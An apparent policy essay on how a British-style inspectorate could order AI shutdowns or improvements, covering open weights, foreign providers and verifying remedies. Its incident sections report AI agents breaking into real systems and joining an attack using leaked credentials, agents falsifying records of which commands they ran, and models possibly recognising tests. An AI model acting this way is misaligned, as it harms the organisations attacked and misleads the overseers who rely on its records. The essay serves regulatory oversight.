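California's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), which Governor Newsom vetoed, would have required developers to be able to carry out a "full shutdown". The bill defined this as stopping the training of a model, the model itself and any versions derived from it, but only where the developer controlled them. This limit is fair, since nobody should be penalised for failing to do the impossible. But it also means that a developer could comply fully while thousands of other people kept running its published weights.

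People who run copies of a model don't need much equipment. A model with a trillion parameters, at one byte per parameter, takes up about 1,000 gigabytes. A server with eight chips of 192 gigabytes each has 1,536 gigabytes of memory, so one server is enough to run the model, although training it may have taken tens of thousands of chips. Officials could serve notices on the people who run copies, but while a British bank would probably obey, a criminal who had rented a server under a false name would not.

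A notice can therefore be fully effective against open weights only before the developer publishes them. Section 22 covers activities that are likely to happen, so a similar power for AI would let an inspector forbid a release that the developer had announced. The inspector would have to be fairly sure of the danger, and would often have only the developer's own tests as evidence.

### Foreign providers

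The British government rejected calls for an AI kill switch in September 2026. *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences* (Hale, 2026) argues in its headline that a British switch would not protect the country from superintelligences built in America. That is a good argument against relying on such a switch to prevent a global catastrophe, but a weaker one against more ordinary uses, because a regulator can act on whatever is within the country's borders.

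In Britain that might be a data centre that hosts the model, an office whose engineers run it, or a business that has built it into a product. But a ban on supplying British customers would protect them only from dangers from their own use of the model. To stop a dangerous test in California, Britain would need the American authorities to have a similar power and to be willing to use it when foreigners were at risk.

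### Services that depend on the model

In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, and so many users complained that it brought the old model back for paying customers within days. Those users mostly liked the old model's manner. Losing a model could do much more harm to a hospital that had built it into its appointment system. McEachran (2026), in *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'*, warns that a shutdown could disrupt work around the world and advises organisations to plan for one.

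SB 1047 would have required a developer to consider whether shutting down a model could disrupt critical infrastructure. A developer knows who its customers are but often doesn't know what they use the model for, and it may know nothing about its customers' customers. An inspector who had to find this out during an emergency would probably get it wrong.

The inspector could prepare for this by first issuing an improvement notice that requires the developer to ask its largest customers which essential services rely on the model, and to test whether those services could switch to an earlier version. A prohibition notice could then end access immediately for everyone else but give those services a few more days, unless the danger came from the services themselves.

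### Harm that is not physical injury

Legislators would need a wider definition of harm than the one in section 22. SB 1047's list of critical harms included cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that caused at least $500 million of damage, and the AI Kill Switch Act uses $100 million. Sums like these suit a court deciding on a penalty after the damage is done. An inspector on 6 July could not have estimated the cost of an attack that had not started, and the damage to Hugging Face may never have come near either figure.

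Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 has a more useful definition. Section 3ZA covers unauthorised acts that cause serious damage to human welfare, the environment, the economy or national security, or create a significant risk of it. Damage to human welfare includes disruption of health services, transport, communications, or supplies of money, food, water or energy. An inspector could judge whether an agent was likely to cause disruption of that kind without estimating its financial cost.

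The attack on Hugging Face might still not qualify, because Hugging Face is not a hospital or a power company. That is another reason to list break-ins to other organisations' systems separately. This rule could catch trivial cases, such as an agent guessing the password to an empty test account, but the inspector would not have to serve a notice over those.

### What an inspector would need to know

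According to Feldgoise and colleagues, before ordering a shutdown an official has to know where an incident is coming from, which intervention would stop it with the least disruption, who can carry it out, and how to check that it has worked. In July 2026, even OpenAI could not have identified the source of the attack until a week after it happened.

The work of Wijk and colleagues gives some idea of the resources an investigation needs. They had six days to examine about 1,300 transcripts of agents' work and a dump of around 1.2 million entries from the message board. No one could read it all in that time, so they depended heavily on AI agents, which were often unreliable. They used roughly $400,000 of computing credits, or about $67,000 a day. HSE charges firms £188 an hour for its inspectors' time, and an AI inspectorate would have to recover much larger sums or get free use of the developer's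 models.

About 7% of the transcripts used as evidence contained false records, because agents had found a way to make it look as if they had run one command when they had run another. The examples the researchers found were small tests, but the AI tools they searched with missed at least one case. An inspector would therefore need records that the agents could not alter, such as network traffic logs recorded outside the sandboxes.

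Inspectors would also need to listen to people who have worked closely with a model. Before OpenAI released the flattering version of GPT-4o, its standard tests looked good, and an inspector who read only the scores would also have let the release go ahead. But some of OpenAI's expert testers had said the model seemed slightly off, and the company later said that releasing it had been the wrong decision.

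Most people with this kind of experience work for AI companies. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, a report on how California should carry out its frontier AI law, says the companies hold much of the relevant expertise and the state needs to strengthen its system for evaluating models. Outside groups have some experience too. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR assessed the risks from agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally. The exercise shows that outsiders can do such work, but all four companies took part voluntarily and might not welcome it from someone who could serve notices.

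Britain could recruit from its AI Security Institute, but experts can still have accidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of the institute's 43 runs of a hacking test. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, which was its standard practice at the time but no longer is. A law for AI should not exempt the government's own tests, since under the 1974 Act an inspector could have served the institute only with a Crown notice, which is not legally binding.

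### Judging that a fault is remedied

An inspector can check a new machine guard by looking at it, but it is hard even to know whether an AI developer has found every incident. In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cyber evaluations and found three in which Claude had broken into real systems. In August it discovered that the search had left out some tests with internet access, which included a fourth incident from January. It then searched about 481 million transcripts, used Claude to review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found no other incidents as serious.

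If an inspector had asked in July whether these were all the cases, Anthropic could have said yes in good faith and been wrong. The inspector could check a search by adding invented incidents to the transcripts and counting how many it finds. That check would not have revealed the missing transcripts, so the inspector would also need a complete list of the company's tests.

Repeated trials can show whether a common fault has gone. Claude took unsanctioned actions in 9 of the institute's 43 runs, or about 21%. If a repair had changed nothing and the runs were independent, the chance of n clean runs in a row would be (34/43)ⁿ. This falls below 5% when n is 13, so 13 clean runs in a row would be fairly good evidence that the repair had an effect.

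Rare faults take far more trials to rule out. To be 95% confident that a fault occurs in fewer than one run in r, an inspector needs about 3r clean runs, which is 30,000 runs for a rate of one in 10,000. OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents in July. If there were 20,000, a fault at that rate would appear twice on average, and even one occurrence could lead to serious harm. A single agent found working Hugging Face credentials on the internet and posted them on the message board, and hundreds of others later joined the attack.

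The calculation also assumes that models behave the same way in tests as in real use. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists among its limitations that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. If so, a model might have a clean record only because it recognised the tests.

METR wants investigators of such incidents to establish what caused the behaviour, including whether particular training runs reinforced it. It also wants them to establish whether the developer's planned remedies would deal with the cause. According to The Decoder, METR thinks a full investigation could take weeks or months.

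An inspector who had halted a model could hardly wait that long before letting it restart. A more practical approach would be to allow the restart once the model was shown to be contained, which engineers can test by attacking the sandbox themselves, and to deal with the model's behaviour through an improvement notice with a longer deadline. This would suit the July incident, but not a model that customers were already using to write malicious software, because a sandbox can't separate a public chatbot from its users.

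### How far experts can judge the risk

METR's reviews of Anthropic in autumn 2026 show how uncertain even specialists can be. In its August report, Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low, partly because its models were unlikely to have strong hidden abilities and very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody had noticed.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed as a best guess that the risk had been low in July. Their main reason was the models' limited abilities, not the quality of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Some examples Anthropic had left out of the public version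 made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

This was a fairly light review. The reviewers relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company could have vetoed publication, although it removed nothing. An inspector could demand more access, but that would not necessarily settle the question. In November METR published two further assessments after seeing extensive private data about how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says much of the private evidence had several plausible interpretations, and Anthropic's own researchers were also very uncertain. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk had been low, but thought the models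 might already have passed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying this evidence could help competitors. A tribunal would need to see such evidence in private, so the public would have to take the tribunal's decision partly on trust.

An inspector who reached the same conclusions as Jurkovic and colleagues would have had no good case for a prohibition notice, because they thought the risk was low. An improvement notice would have fitted their findings much better. It could have given Anthropic a few months to improve its monitoring and produce stronger evidence. It could also have required Anthropic to finish this work before using a more capable model internally, since the main reason for thinking the July models safe was their limited abilities. The inspector would have had to specify in the schedule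 what evidence would be enough, and the experts could offer only partial guidance on that.
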